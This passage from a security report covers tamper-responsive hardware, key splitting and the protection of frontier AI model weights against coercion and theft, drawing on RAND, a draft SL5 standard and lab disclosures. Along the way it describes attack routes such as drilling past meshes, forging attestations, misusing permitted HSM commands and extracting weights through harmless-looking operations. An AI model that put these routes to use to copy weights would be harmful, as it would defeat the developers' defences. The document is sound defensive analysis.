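In general, any *t* of the *n* secrets are enough if the owner publishes the right coefficients. In a test with 20 secrets, Zhang and colleagues recovered a key from 12 of them in less than five milliseconds. They also prove that someone with fewer than *t* of the secrets and too few of the servers' shares learns nothing about the key.

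This scheme protects the key very well against a volcano but poorly against coercion. All the personal factors belong to one person, so the wrench factor is 1. The owner can still recreate the key after destroying every device, and he cannot erase his fingerprints. A coercer who knows this has no reason to believe him when he says the key is gone.

A company that wants to survive disasters should rely on well-separated shares instead. It should also keep personal factors out of any key it may have to destroy, because otherwise it would have to list what its employees remember in step two of the erasure procedure.

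## Building hardware that destroys its keys when attacked

A key holder can rarely erase a key safely during an attack, so the device that stores it may have to erase it automatically. *Tamper response* is a device's automatic reaction to a detected physical attack. The reaction is usually *zeroization*, which means overwriting or otherwise destroying the keys inside.

Strong walls alone cannot protect a key from an attacker who has time. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) cites a 1973 lecture by David Boak, who thought that even the best safes could resist an expert for only several minutes. The paper notes that steel has not become correspondingly harder since then.

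### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose burglars steal an HSM from a server room, take it to a workshop and start drilling.

1. **Enclosure.** The drill enters a layer of hard resin. Inside the resin is a *mesh*, a fragile foil of thin conductive lines wrapped around the electronics.
2. **Sensors.** The drill cuts one line or connects two, which changes the mesh's electrical resistance. Other sensors measure temperature, supply voltage and radiation.
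3. **Independent power.** The burglars unplugged the device hours ago, but an internal battery keeps the sensors running. An HSM, as Götte and Scheuermann define it, has power at all times and destroys its contents if it loses power.
4. **Decision circuit.** A small circuit compares the readings with fixed limits. It has to be inside the mesh, and it must treat a missing signal as an attack, or the burglars could silence the alarm by cutting a wire.
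5. **Zeroization.** The circuit overwrites the keys.
6. **Dead state.** The device stops working. It has also destroyed the private key that proved its identity, so the burglars can't alter it and put it back in the rack as if nothing had happened.

Steps 2 to 5 must finish before the drill reaches the memory. If the mesh is 10 millimetres from the memory and the drill advances one millimetre a second, the device has ten seconds, which is plenty. But a bullet at 400 metres a second covers the same distance in 25 microseconds. Götte and Scheuermann therefore recommend making a device either tough enough for the erasing circuit to survive until it has finished, or so brittle that any blow destroys the memory first.

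Cryptographic erasure lets a device respond quickly to an attack. If the device encrypts a gigabyte of secrets under a 32-byte master key, it only has to overwrite those 32 bytes to make the secrets unreadable.

### Keys that outlast the power

A memory chip keeps its data for a time after it is switched off. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, and cold slows the leak. In 2008 a Princeton-led team found that chips cooled to about −50°C kept more than 99 per cent of their bits for ten minutes without power. The static memory in which HSMs usually store their master key also keeps data longer when it is cold.

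A device should therefore overwrite its keys while it still has power, and do so as soon as the temperature falls below a safe limit. IBM's 4758, a well-documented HSM from around 2000, had temperature and radiation sensors to protect its static memory. However, a device set to erase its keys at −15°C may do so in an unheated lorry in winter.

A memory cell that stores the same value for years can wear unevenly and afterwards tend to show that value when switched on. Overwriting the cell doesn't repair the wear. The usual remedy is to keep changing how the device stores the key. If the key begins with 1011, the device might store 1011 for an hour, then the opposite, 0100, for the next, and record which version is current. Each cell then spends about half its life at each value, so its wear reveals little about the key.

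### What certification covers

The main American standard for such devices is FIPS 140-3, which NIST published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It relies on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which defines up to four security levels in each of 11 areas, so a buyer should check a device's level for physical security specifically. The relevant levels for valuable keys are 3 and 4. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and the testing laboratory atsec's *FIPS 140 3 overview* (2019) describe the differences.

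| Requirement | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper detection and response | At removable covers and doors | Around the entire enclosure |
| Abnormal operating conditions | Built-in protection, or laboratory tests showing that they do not compromise security | Built-in protection |
| Deliberately induced faults | No equivalent requirement | Built-in protection |
| Operator login | Identifies the individual | Uses more than one factor |

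At Level 3, the standard requires a device to detect intrusion only at its covers and doors, so the hardness of a side wall may be all that stops an attacker from drilling through it. At Level 4, the device must detect drilling anywhere on the enclosure. Level 3 is reasonable in a guarded room where someone will respond within minutes, but the owner should insist on Level 4 physical security for a device that an attacker could take away and study for months.

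The date of a certificate also matters, because two devices certified at the same level may have faced somewhat different tests. ISO (2025) withdrew the 2012 edition of the international standard and published a new one in February 2025. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance from September 2025 on reusing evidence from physical tests, and from November 2026 on environmental testing.

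Certification does not establish how the device's administrators would behave under threat, or whether the factory secretly altered the unit a customer received. It also doesn't cover the computers that send requests to the device. A device can meet every physical requirement and still accept a sequence of permitted commands that releases a key, as happened with the IBM module described below.

### Meshes

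Most commercial HSMs use a mesh. The 4758 checks its mesh for broken lines, short circuits and changes in conductivity. An attacker can try to pass a probe between the lines, go around the mesh where the lid meets the circuit board, or disable the circuit that monitors it. Manufacturers respond by making the lines finer, wrapping the mesh around the whole device and avoiding any single component whose failure would disable the alarm.

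Small changes to the mesh are hard to measure. Götte and Scheuermann consider a mesh 100 millimetres square in which an attacker short-circuits a patch five millimetres square. The patch covers 0.25 per cent of the mesh's area, so the resistance changes by about 0.25 per cent. To detect this, the device must measure resistance precisely and use a mesh whose resistance hardly varies with temperature.

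Heat limits what a mesh can protect. In the same paper's example, heat from a processor has to pass through five millimetres of resin covering 25 square centimetres. Each watt makes the processor two degrees hotter than the air outside. If it can safely run 60 degrees hotter, it can use 30 watts, compared with a theoretical 600 watts under an ordinary cooler. Thirty watts is enough to sign messages but not to run a large AI model. An Nvidia H100 accelerator, which can draw 700 watts, would have to run 1,400 degrees hotter than the air behind the same layer of resin.

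### Enclosures that generate their own key

A battery-powered mesh has a limited life because the device erases itself when the battery runs out. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) discusses an alternative in which the enclosure generates a key. The enclosure uses a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), a set of tiny manufacturing variations that works like an object's fingerprint. Here, the variations are differences in capacitance, the ability to store charge, between parts of the mesh.

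When the device powers on, it measures the mesh and turns the readings into a wrapping key, which decrypts the other keys. The wrapping key does not exist while the device is off, so the device needs no battery to protect it. If someone drills through the mesh during that time, the measurements change, the device computes the wrong key, and the stored keys stay encrypted.

The readings also change with temperature and age, so the device has to correct small errors without correcting the effects of an attack. Suppose it rounds each reading to a step ten units wide, with the original value in the middle. It then tolerates a drift of five units either way, so a drill that shifts a reading by four units goes undetected. With a step six units wide, the device would detect the drill, but a hot day that shifted the reading by 3.5 units would lock the owner out.

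Such an enclosure is also slow to respond. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), generating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. A running device already has its keys in memory, so it also needs those sensors. Götte and Scheuermann write that one leading design, which measures more than 30 separate lines, needs expensive circuitry and can cover only a limited area.

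Radio waves can protect a larger space. A transmitter inside a metal case sends a signal, and receivers measure its reflections, which change if someone inserts an object. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) applies the idea to whole computers, and *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a panel whose reflections a computer can vary. An earlier design built from Wi-Fi parts is probably much cheaper than a fine mesh, but Götte and Scheuermann consider its protection weaker and less predictable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cautions that the radio prototype it cites had been tested only with metal probes.

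### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann propose an *inertial HSM*, in which a cheap, coarse mesh spins around a stationary computer, too fast for anyone to tamper with the mesh. The mesh only has to sweep over every part of the computer once per turn, so it can have gaps that let in cooling air. The researchers expect this to allow ten to a hundred times the computing power of a conventional HSM.

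An attacker would first try to stop the mesh, so a sensor on the rotating part measures the outward acceleration, *a* = ω²*r*, where ω is the speed of rotation and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 turns a minute and ten centimetres from the axis, this is about 100 times gravity (100 g). Halving the mesh's speed cuts the reading to a quarter, which even a cheap sensor can detect. An attacker could also try to rotate with the mesh, but people can tolerate only about 20 g for more than a few seconds. A robot would have to match the mesh's speed to within about 50 parts per million to stay over the same small patch for ten seconds.

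The prototype exceeded 1,000 turns a minute when clamped to a workbench. A lamp shining on solar cells powered the rotating part and an infrared link carried its data, and both worked at full speed. The researchers also tested an acceleration sensor made for the car industry, placed 5.5 centimetres from the axis. After they corrected its fixed errors, its readings closely matched the formula, although the remaining error reached 8 per cent at 95 turns a minute. They concluded that a simple threshold should detect attempts to stop the mesh.

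Ordinary movement should not cause false alarms. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake produced a ground acceleration of about 0.3 g, and a car crash at 30 kilometres an hour produces about 10 g, both far below 100 g. The motor needs an estimated ten watts at most, so a large laptop battery could run it for ten hours.

These results show that the rotation, power supply and braking sensor work. They are much weaker evidence that the device would defeat a skilled attacker, because the experiments did not include an attempted break-in. The mesh moves slowly near the axis, and the prototype has an acknowledged weak spot where the shaft passes through the mesh. The prototype also has room for only one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers.

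### Enclosures for AI accelerators

AI accelerators mostly depend on a different kind of protection called *confidential computing*, which encrypts a program's data in memory so that the server's administrator can't read it. The processor also produces an *attestation*, a signed proof of its identity and the software it runs. A company can program its key vault to release a decryption key only to a machine with a valid attestation.

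In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Together they affected products from Intel and AMD, and TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI accelerators. The attacks let someone with physical access to a server and less than about $1,000 of equipment read protected data or forge attestations.

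Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. This matters to a company that fears coercion, because a coercer who can make a data-centre technician open a rack has the access these attacks require. The coercer could then use a forged attestation to make the vault release the key, without coercing a key holder. Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and in their draft SL5 standard they call for tamper protection around the accelerator's processors and memory.

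Several 2025 proposals describe hardware that would destroy its keys when attacked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing an AI chip, its memory and a second processor in one sealed enclosure. The second processor, called the *guarantee processor*, would check everything that enters or leaves the chip and could enforce rules about how the chip is used. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would wipe the secrets on both processors, including the key that signs statements about what the chip is doing. Several chips could also share an enclosure and a guarantee processor.

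*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends protecting every component such a system relies on. It suggests exploring PUFs as a way to avoid batteries, since a PUF enclosure protects a chip while it is switched off and can keep checking for tampering once it is running.

These proposals are mainly meant to let outsiders verify how a company uses its chips, so the attacker may be the chips' owner. Wiping the keys would not stop an owner who only wants the computing power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore describes ways to disable the chip. One is to make the chip depend on data that it can't decrypt once the key is destroyed. Another is to build in thousands or millions of *antifuses*, tiny connections that the chip can change once and never change back. The chip works only if the antifuses are in the right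 pattern, which the tamper response ruins.

A developer protecting its own weights from a coercer has less reason to destroy the chip. Once the secrets are erased, destroying the chip doesn't make them safer, though it stops anyone from returning an altered chip to service. It also makes false alarms and sabotage more expensive for the developer, especially if many accelerators share an enclosure.

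This developer's main difficulty is that the weights are readable while the chip is using them. An accelerator that has 200 gigabytes of memory and can write eight terabytes a second needs at least 25 milliseconds to overwrite all of it, which is fast enough against a drill but not against an explosive charge. Encrypting the memory under a key inside the processor leaves much less to erase. The proposals are untested designs, so their response times and false-alarm rates are unknown.

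### The people who can still open it

Tamper response protects against someone who breaks into a device, but a coercer can instead look for someone authorized to open it or change how it works.

| Person | What a coercer can demand | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Use the keys, add a user or relax an alarm setting | The device requires approval from several people who do not share a manager |
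| Firmware signer | Sign software that releases the keys | Several people must sign, or the device erases its keys before installing anything new |
| Manufacturer's employee | Keep a copy of a device's identity key, or ship a device with a disabled sensor | The owner generates the important keys and spreads shares across different makes of device |
| Maintenance technician | Plant a hidden component while the alarm is off | Staff remove the keys first, and witnesses watch the repair |

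Erasing the keys before every update is the most reliable defence against a coerced firmware signer, because any hostile software is then installed on a device that holds no keys. The owner has to restore the keys afterwards.

Technicians can repair an inertial HSM because it is not permanently sealed in resin. Götte and Scheuermann describe how this maintenance might work. The device first transfers its secrets to a spare and deletes its own copies. The operator then gives a technician a physical token that can switch off only that device, and only during a set period. Afterwards, the operator checks that the device still has its cryptographic identity, which it would have destroyed if tampered with. For very sensitive devices, independent witnesses could attend, as they do at the DNSSEC ceremonies.

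These checks mainly protect against a technician who opens the wrong device or works at the wrong time. A coerced technician with a valid token could still add a component during the authorized repair. The witnesses therefore need to know what the inside of the device should look like, or the owner should destroy the old device and buy a new one.

### A key in three parts that one person could extract

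Many banks used IBM's 4758 in their cash-machine systems. Its hardware had earned the highest physical rating under an earlier version of the FIPS standard. The module stored one master key inside and kept all its other keys outside in encrypted form. To move a key from one module to another, the bank needed the same wrapping key in both. Three people each carried one part of that wrapping key and entered it separately, so that none of them would know the whole key.

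In 2008, Küsters and Truderung, in *Reducing Protocol Analysis with XOR to the XOR-free Case*, found that the third person could defeat this arrangement alone. He needed only his own part, permission to enter it, access to other ordinary commands, and a copy of an encrypted key that the bank was moving between modules. By using the commands in an unintended way, he could make the module give him that key unencrypted. If the bank used that key to calculate customers' PINs, he could work out the PIN for any account.

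The wrench factor was therefore 1 instead of 3. The other two people only had to do their normal jobs, and nobody had to open the module or break a cipher. No tamper sensor would have reacted, because the module received only valid commands.

Mike Bond had already published attacks on the same set of commands in 2001, and IBM had found a stronger one itself. In response to Bond's attacks, IBM recommended either replacing the three-part procedure with public-key encryption or restricting commands so that no single role could carry out an attack. Cortier, Keighren and Steel had shown in 2007 that public-key encryption also needed restrictions on who could use which commands, according to Küsters and Truderung.

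Küsters and Truderung found their own attack with software that searches every way an attacker could combine the commands. The software took about 109 seconds to find the attack on the original system, and under a minute to verify each of five restricted versions. A company that builds a vault can analyze the vault's commands the same way, assuming the attacker has everything a coerced key holder would have. The analysis covers only a mathematical model, so it will miss programming errors and any command the model leaves out.

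Fewer commands also mean fewer ways to combine them. A vault that only needs to unwrap one kind of key should not have general commands for importing, exporting and converting keys.

### False alarms

A device with sensitive tamper detection will sometimes destroy its keys when there is no attack. Suppose a company has 1,000 such devices and each has a false alarm once in 50 years on average. The company should expect 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 false alarms a year. It would lose a device's keys every two or three weeks, even though each device is very reliable on its own.

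Adding sensors can make false alarms more frequent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable the system by defeating one of them. If a device has ten sensors and each has a false alarm once in 500 years, the device has one every 50 years. Requiring two sensors to trigger together would prevent most false alarms, but if only two sensors cover a spot, an attacker has to disable only one of them.

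The company therefore needs to keep each key in more than one device. Suppose staff replace a device within a week of a false alarm, and an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of secretly defeating any given device. With two copies, there is a 4 per cent chance that one device has a false alarm during the year, and then a 0.038 per cent chance that the other has one in the following week. Multiplying these gives a 0.0015 per cent chance of losing the key that year.

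| Where the company keeps the key | Devices | Annual chance of loss | Annual chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| A full copy in each device | 2 | 0.0015% | 0.2% |
| A full copy in each device | 3 | Less than 0.000001% | 0.3% |
| One share in each device, any two of which recover the key | 3 | 0.005% | 0.0003% |

Each full copy of the key makes accidental loss less likely but gives an attacker another device to break into and another set of staff to coerce. Under these assumptions, shares are slightly more likely to be lost than two full copies but hundreds of times harder to steal. The devices should use the shares without assembling the key, as in threshold decryption, because a machine that recombines them would become the easiest target.

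These figures depend on fast replacement and independent failures. If 1,000 devices hold 500 keys in pairs, the company will lose a key about once in 130 years if replacements take a week, but about once in ten years if they take three months. A power failure or a faulty software update could make every device in a building erase its keys, and a fire could destroy them all. If such an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, extra copies in the same building hardly help. The copies of each key should be kept at separate sites, preferably on devices from different manufacturers.

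Götte and Scheuermann suggest reducing losses by acting on early warnings, such as a weak battery or a worn bearing. The device would copy its secrets to a running spare before anything triggers the alarm. But this requires a command that sends the secrets out of the device. A coercer who can fake a warning and choose the spare can use that command to get the keys, so the device should send them only to spares that several people have approved in advance.

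Frequent false alarms will probably also lead staff to assume that a real alarm is false. If the company suffers one real attack every ten years, staff will see about 200 false alarms for each real one. A coercer can exploit this by deliberately setting off a device and waiting for the company to restore the key. If recovery takes fewer people than normal use, or brings all the holders to one place at short notice, it is an easier target than the device. Restoring a key should therefore take at least as many approvals as using it, and staff should inspect the dead device before recovery starts.

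## Finding the keys that guard frontier model weights

Most of the examples so far gave the developer one key to guard, but a company that trains and runs frontier models has many more, and some of them belong to its suppliers. The company can find these keys by following a model from training to the archive and asking at each stage who could let an outsider read, run or alter the weights.

### From training to the archive

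During training, thousands of accelerators each hold part of the model and constantly exchange results. They periodically save a *checkpoint*, a complete copy of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. If the company keeps one checkpoint a day from a 90-day run, it has 90 files to protect, and the last few may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. After training, the company sends the finished weights to the data centres that serve customers, loads them into accelerators there, and stores a backup elsewhere.

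At least seven kinds of key protect the weights along the way.

| Key | Whom a coercer could force, and to do what | Splitting | Erasure | Tamper response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A key holder, to decrypt a checkpoint or the finished model | Yes, for the wrapping key | Yes, when the company discards the file | Yes, in the HSMs |
| Transport | A network administrator, to weaken a link, or a courier, to give up a drive | Only for keys to drives | Yes, after each session or delivery | Yes, in the encrypting devices |
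| Accelerator identity | A chip-factory employee, to copy the key | No, the chip needs the whole key | Yes, when the chip retires | Yes |
| Attestation | The administrator of the checking service, to approve a hostile machine | Yes, for changes to the approved list | Yes, when the chip retires | Yes, for the key in the chip |
| Code signing | A release engineer or the chip maker, to sign hostile code | Yes | Only after replacing the key | Yes, in the HSMs |
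| Model signing | A release manager, to sign an altered model | Yes | Only after replacing the key | Yes, in the HSMs |
| Backup | A key holder, to decrypt the file, or a storage company, to hand it over | Yes, with a high threshold | Yes, when the company discards the backup | Risky if it could destroy the only key |

Storage keys most resemble the single key in the earlier examples. Each checkpoint should have its own data key, so the company can erase the keys to old checkpoints on a schedule. If it keeps only the keys for the last five checkpoints from the 90-day run, a coercer can demand five files instead of 90.

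Most transport keys have no human holder, because the machines create one for each session and then discard it. A coercer would instead force an administrator to turn off the encryption or install a weak version. For links between sites, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two encrypting devices in series, each from a different supplier. If an employee of one supplier weakens its device, the other still encrypts the traffic. But if the same administrator manages both devices, a coercer needs to force only that person to disable both.

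An accelerator's identity key is a secret number that the factory burns into fuses inside the chip. The chip uses it to prove to a remote computer that it is genuine. Nobody can change the number, so if a factory employee has kept a copy, an impostor can use it to impersonate the chip until the developer finds out and stops trusting that chip. The developer could guard against this by installing a second identity key after delivery and requiring both.

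A checking service compares each chip's signed attestation with a list of approved software. A coercer doesn't need the chip's key if he can force someone to add his own program to the list, so changing the list should require several people.

At least two companies hold code-signing keys. Under the draft standard, accelerators accept only firmware that the chip maker has signed, even from someone with full control of the host computer. They also check a signature on every other program. But the developer can't impose its own threshold on the chip maker's key. If a government forces the chip maker to sign hostile firmware, that firmware can disable the chip's memory protection, encryption and attestation all at once. The developer can at least refuse automatic updates and require several of its own staff to approve each update.

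Model signing protects the weights from alteration. In a separate table of controls for model weights, RAND recommends verifying them with hashes and digital signatures. A coercer who can force a signature might put a sabotaged model into service. The signers can't detect sabotage by inspecting hundreds of billions of numbers, so they should compare the file's hash with one the training system recorded independently. Companies release models rarely enough that a high signing threshold and a delay of several days would cause little disruption.

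The company should rarely need the backup key, which makes it the easiest to split among distant holders. The firm that stores the encrypted backup should not hold a share of the key, because a court or a criminal could then get the backup and part of the key from the same place.

### The copy that is running

An archived model can stay encrypted for years, but a model that serves customers has to be decrypted inside the accelerators all day, because in practice accelerators can only compute on unencrypted weights. Splitting the storage key does not protect this running copy, because the machines have already used the key and a coercer can target them directly.

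People also cannot approve every decryption. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 servers and each restarts once every 30 days, which makes about 33 restarts a day. If four key holders had to approve the decryption at each restart, they would have to give about 133 approvals a day in total, many of them at night, and would soon stop reading the requests.

The company will therefore automate the process with a vault that releases the data key to any accelerator whose attestation matches an approved list. The key holders approve changes to the list, but a coercer can now obtain the weights without coercing any of them. He can force engineers to sign a program that copies the weights, or have a technician physically attack a running machine, as in the 2025 attacks on confidential computing. If using the wrapping key requires four of seven holders but any two engineers can sign and install new code,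 the wrench factor for the model is 2.

The program can extract weights without looking like a copying tool. RAND points out that someone can get all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time. An engineer can also extract weights through a training tool that accepts any scoring formula and reports the score. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related attack that combines several operations that are individually harmless and approved. They suggest making the firmware enforce an approved sequence, or merging the operations into larger blocks that someone has checked as a whole.

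RAND's most ambitious remedy is a variant of the HSM that holds the weights themselves. The device would run the model and return answers, and could also fine-tune it, but would have no command for exporting the weights. Employees could not hand them over even if every one of them cooperated with the coercer. The coercer could still force them to use the model for him, and RAND says the design does not prevent abuse of permitted commands.

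RAND knew of no such device when it published the proposal in 2024. One unsolved question is how to copy the weights to another device when the company needs more capacity. Any command that does this can also be used to export the weights, so the receiving device has to prove its identity, and whoever approves new devices becomes a target.

A company may also use the same weights in two products and guard them less carefully in one. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that examines the company's report from a security perspective, Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5, but its filters block more requests. Someone who decrypts the weights on a Fable 5 server has Mythos 5 without the filters, so the public product's servers need as much protection as those for the restricted one.

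### A terabyte and 256 bits

Another way to protect the running copy is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold it. Over a link limited to one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to get out, but a 256-bit key would take only about a quarter of a millisecond.

| Limit on output | Time for a terabyte of weights | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 26 billionths of a second |
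| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.26 thousandths of a second |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year | 20 years | 0.02 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 0.3 seconds |

RAND suggests the two slowest limits as examples. The 5 per cent limit would apply to all connections to the protected machines at Security Level 4, and the hourly limit to a server on which researchers at Level 3 can run their own code.

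The weights are about 31 billion times as long as the key, so no limit on transfer speed can usefully slow the theft of both. A link that took a century to send the weights would send the key in a tenth of a second.

The 93-day estimate is also optimistic. RAND warns that a thief may need only four bits of each weight for a model that still performs well. If the company stores 16 bits per weight, the thief needs only a quarter of the file, which would take 23 days to steal. RAND advises planning for at least a tenfold reduction in size, which would cut the time to nine days. To make stealing a tenth of the file take a year, the company would have to lower the limit to about 25 kilobits a second.

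Such a limit is much harder to accept for a public service, because its answers have to leave through the same link. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave. They note that the limit assumes the model is much larger than the output the company needs. A 20-gigabyte model would leave through a one-megabit link in less than two days, and they call for other controls in such cases.

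A stolen key is useless without the encrypted weights. Encryption doesn't make the weights smaller, so a limit on outbound data slows the theft of encrypted and readable copies equally. The danger comes from encrypted copies kept where the limit doesn't apply, such as a backup at a storage company or a drive being carried by a courier.

The draft SL5 standard forbids network links between the most protected groups of machines and requires any transfer too large for the output limit to go on an encrypted drive. Someone who robs the courier gets the whole encrypted file at once and then needs only the 256-bit key. The company should therefore encrypt each drive under a new key and release that key only after the drive arrives. If the drive disappears, the company can erase the key without losing anything, because the sending site still has the weights. A coercer who stole the drive then has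 no reason to pursue the staff at either site, provided he knows about this rule and believes the company follows it.

### What RAND asks for at the highest level

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a benchmark set of measures for each of its five security levels. Its demands on keys increase with the level:

- Level 1 asks for at least 128-bit encryption on a best-effort basis.
- Level 2 asks for 256-bit encryption and a system that manages all the keys.
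- Level 3 keeps the keys and the weights on machines that do nothing less secure.
- Level 4 generates the key inside a protected area of the processor and never lets it out.
- Level 5 adds an *irrecoverable key policy*.

The irrecoverable key policy forbids any alternative way to retrieve a key that protects the weights or access to them. If someone loses the password or security key, "those data are lost forever", and nobody can appeal to a higher authority for access. This removes emergency routes such as help desk password resets, which a coercer could force an engineer to request if the normal route needed too many people. The policy does not require anyone to erase keys, despite what its name may suggest.

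The policy seems compatible with a threshold, since a 4-of-7 split is the normal way to use the key. Adding a second group of two executives who can together recover the key when the seven are unavailable would break the rule and lower the wrench factor from 4 to 2.

RAND's separate table of controls also recommends backing up the weights regularly. The two recommendations are compatible if the company encrypts the backup with a different key instead of backing up the original key. The backup key's threshold must then be as high as the original's, or a coercer will target the backup's key holders. RAND accepts the risk to availability. At Level 5, staff may not break a security rule even to fix a system that has stopped working.

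Under RAND's Level 5, senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive material also receive physical protection, such as guards, and support from counterintelligence specialists, to make them harder to threaten or extort. This is the only measure in RAND's benchmarks explicitly intended to prevent extortion.

Protection for employees appears oddly late in RAND's security levels. RAND means Level 3 to stop crime syndicates and insiders, and its own ratings give a syndicate a good chance of success with extortion against an ordinary company. The Level 3 measures restrict what a frightened employee can do. At least two people have to approve changes to sensitive code, a security reviewer checks any sensitive action first, and copying the full weights takes several people, including a senior executive. But these measures do nothing to protect the employee. A company at Level 3 could afford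 some protection, such as a security check of each key holder's home and a phone number to call at any hour.

### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026. It supplements a large NIST catalogue of security controls and focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A web copy updated in June 2026 is still version 0.1 and lists 43 controls.

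The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. It puts the weights in *Weight Enclaves*, isolated groups of machines, each at a single site. The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no outside connections. Programmers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, and every program must be tested and signed before it goes in.

Four of its requirements bear directly on keys:

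| Requirement | What it does against coercion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two people authorize sensitive operations, and one of them must be a specially vetted custodian | One coerced person is not enough | Two coerced people are |
| Each accelerator stores its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer cannot read | An administrator cannot copy them | He may still be able to make the chip use them |
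| The chip has protection against tampering wherever it holds readable data | It obstructs a coerced technician | Erasing the data in response is optional |
| Accelerators run only signed code | A coercer needs a signature | How many people must sign |

The draft lets a company enforce two-person approval through *split knowledge* or an approval workflow. Under split knowledge, each person holds part of the key and neither can act alone. In an approval workflow, software counts two approvals and then uses a key it already has. Split knowledge resists coercion much better, because a coercer can defeat the workflow by forcing its administrator to record a false approval. Anyone assessing a company against the draft should ask which method it chose.

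Two people are also too few for the specimen threat specification earlier in this report, which assumes that a foreign intelligence service can reach three holders. The draft doesn't prevent a company from requiring four. A company that does so should also raise the number of custodians. Otherwise a coercer could block access by detaining just the few people with the right clearance.

The draft's guidance on code signing only refers readers to NIST's general control for managing cryptographic keys. It doesn't specify a threshold, a recovery procedure or what to do when a signer reports a threat. The omission may reflect the draft's focus on preparations that take a long time, since a company can change a signing procedure in weeks. Still, a later version should cover forced signatures because they are one of the easiest ways to defeat the enclaves.

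The draft doesn't mention coercion, duress or extortion. Several of its measures, such as two-person approval, still help against them, but it includes none of the personal protection in RAND's Level 5 benchmark. The draft leaves the details of personnel safeguards to a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework, so the omission may not be an oversight.

The draft's main network also has no publicly accessible parts. It is mainly for a laboratory that uses its best models internally to automate its own research. A company that sells access to the same model needs another copy outside that network, and a coercer will prefer whichever copy is easier to reach.

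### What the laboratories disclose

Anthropic has published the fullest of the accounts considered here. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company ties its safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to the weights, a list of the only programs that staff computers may run, and preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. According to an accompanying Anthropic report, the security measures are meant to protect against non-state attackers.

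A week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. According to its record of changes, version 2.2 of its policy excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or under a state's control from the threats the standard covers. The previous version had explicitly excluded only those who were both. The policy called insiders sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. A coerced key holder fits that definition. Two-party authorization would still obstruct a coerced key holder, but Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop one.

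Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, appears to reverse this. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that security must now protect against insiders. He adds that the company refers to RAND's Level 4 and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. That would cover a chief executive who orders every key holder to approve.

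OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a June 2024 post, states that granting access to the storage for research weights requires approval from several people. In another post that year, OpenAI proposed using future hardware to keep weights encrypted until they reach an accelerator that has proved its identity. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised twice in 2025, recommends security levels based on RAND's for models with particular capabilities, but doesn't specify an approval procedure.

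These are all companies' statements about themselves. An outsider can't tell from the phrase "two-party authorization" whether two people hold parts of a key or a manager clicks a button after an engineer does. Independent verification would mean giving an outside team one approver's credentials and an administrator's help, then publishing whether the team reached the weights. For Level 3 and above, RAND recommends tests with employee credentials.

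Anthropic's reports show why such tests are needed, although the company deserves some credit for publishing the failures. In August 2026 it issued a risk report that corrected the previous one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts an incident from that report. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

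Nobody took any weights. The incident is evidence that a company can be unaware for weeks that someone is misusing a credential. It is not evidence that the storage keys were weak, because an API key lets someone use a model but does not decrypt it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all activity on its sensitive computing clusters. A coerced employee whose activity fell outside that monitoring would be less likely to attract attention.

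The laboratories could publish their thresholds, and any auditor's finding that no administrator can bypass them, without naming the key holders. The section on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report that Anthropic published in early 2026 has less than a page on the security of the weights.

### How many people need access, and who pays

Developers disagree with security specialists, and sometimes with each other, about how many people need access to the weights. Under RAND's Level 3 benchmark, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may copy them.

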